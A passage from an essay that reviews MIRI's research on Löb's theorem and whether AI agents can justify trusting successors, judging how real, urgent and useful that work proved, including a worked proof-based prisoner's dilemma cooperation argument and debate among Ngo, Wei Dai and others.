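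Ngo later adopted a view close to the one the 2018 essay had criticized. In the comments on Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), a reader doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have theories like those of physics. Ngo replied that physics must have looked just as complicated before Newton, and life before Darwin. These examples show that a subject that looks complicated can have a simple theory, though Ngo acknowledged that not every field has one. The examples don't show whether studying self-trust is a good way to find such a theory for intelligence.

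### Whether the problem was real

The critics mostly accepted the mathematical result that an AI that acts only on proofs can't justify in the obvious way trusting a successor with the same proof system. But they doubted that anyone would build such an AI, or that other kinds of AI would have a similar problem.

The more sympathetic of Open Philanthropy's two advisors also distinguished the logical obstacle from the broader problem of deciding whether to trust new AI systems that people will build with the help of AI. The advisor considered this problem real, saying it "really does involve some tricky reasoning", but didn't think work on proof systems was a productive step toward solving it.

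That verdict seems fair. Löb's theorem exposes a gap in the theory of ideal agents, and Christiano's question about how to justify trusting one's own decisions is a good one. But nobody in these exchanges gave an example of a working AI that failed or got stuck because of the theorem.

### Whether it was urgent

The 2013 argument for starting early rested on three assumptions: AIs would eventually do AI research, they would improve themselves through a very long series of changes, and only something like proof could make those changes safe enough. A commenter writing on MIRI's behalf in the 2013 thread expected strongly self-modifying systems to be at least 15 years away.

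The assumption about research has held up well, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research.

The assumption about proof has held up much less well. Today's leading models learn their behaviour from data. When AI agents help to build the next model, they write code and run experiments, and the developers test the model and decide whether to release it. Nobody requires the old model to prove that the new one is safe, or would know how to write such a proof, because the new model's behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training. Open Philanthropy's advisors had agreed in 2016 that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind these models, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning is still the leading method ten years later, so Soares's hope that basic research might change what kind of AI came first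 has not been fulfilled so far.

Making proofs about software easier to produce wouldn't change this much. A proof that a particular program can't crash, for example, only covers fixed code. It doesn't establish whether an AI can trust the judgement of a successor that uses the same proof system.

MIRI also revised its own stated priorities. In May 2016 it added a second research agenda on systems developed from existing machine learning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) restated the theoretical problems with less emphasis on proof. It describes an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and must treat itself as a physical system whose parts can change or conflict. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

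MIRI was therefore right to worry early about AIs that help build other AIs. But the question about proof systems wasn't the most urgent one, because AI developers haven't relied on proofs to decide which successors to trust.

### Whether the work proved useful

The clearest benefits so far have been to other theoretical work. Researchers have used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem and to improve on Solomonoff induction. In the 2016 comments, Soares also mentioned that Löb's theorem itself can help two programs cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

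Suppose two programs can read each other's code and have unlimited time. Each cooperates if T proves that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. It looks as if each must wait for the other. But let S be the sentence "both programs cooperate".

1. If T proves S, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and S is true.
2. T can verify step 1 by examining the two programs. So T proves "if T proves S, then S".
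3. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves S.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

In the dam controller's case, the theorem was an obstacle because the controller needed to prove a statement of trust without first proving the gate safe. Here, the programs' rule makes the statement provable, so the theorem leads them to cooperate. A program that follows the rule can't be exploited as long as T's proofs are correct, since it cooperates only when the other program does. The programs don't need to be copies of each other. Andrew Critch showed in 2016 that the method can also work when programs have time to search only for proofs of limited length.

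The result is elegant, but language models don't decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about one another's code. The paper on this kind of cooperation credits its main result to a researcher who, in the comments on *What just happened*, doubted that agent foundations had much connection to the safety of AIs now in development. The researcher loved the subject and called it "'only' an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". This doubt is fairly strong evidence because the researcher had good reason to think well of the work.

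In 2013, a commenter who worked on computer systems said people should wait at least a decade or two before judging whether MIRI's research had influenced the mainstream. Thirteen years later, the theorists' interest is real, but none of these uses passes Dewey's test of explaining or fixing a problem in a real AI system.

Ngo defends MIRI partly by comparing its work with what other safety researchers did. Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* argues that alignment researchers who took a more practical approach helped the three leading AI companies advance their systems' capabilities. On this view, theoretical work that proved less useful than its authors hoped was at least fairly harmless.

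Wei Dai, another longtime participant in these debates, objected that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team. Ngo answered that the plan failed gracefully because it began with trying to understand agents, and MIRI would have known much more before it built anything dangerous. Dai's objection is reasonable against MIRI's strategy as a whole but much weaker against the research on truth and self-reference. Proving theorems about idealized agents didn't require anyone to build a more capable AI, and it cost little. MIRI's entire budget was about $2 million a year at the time of the 2016 review.
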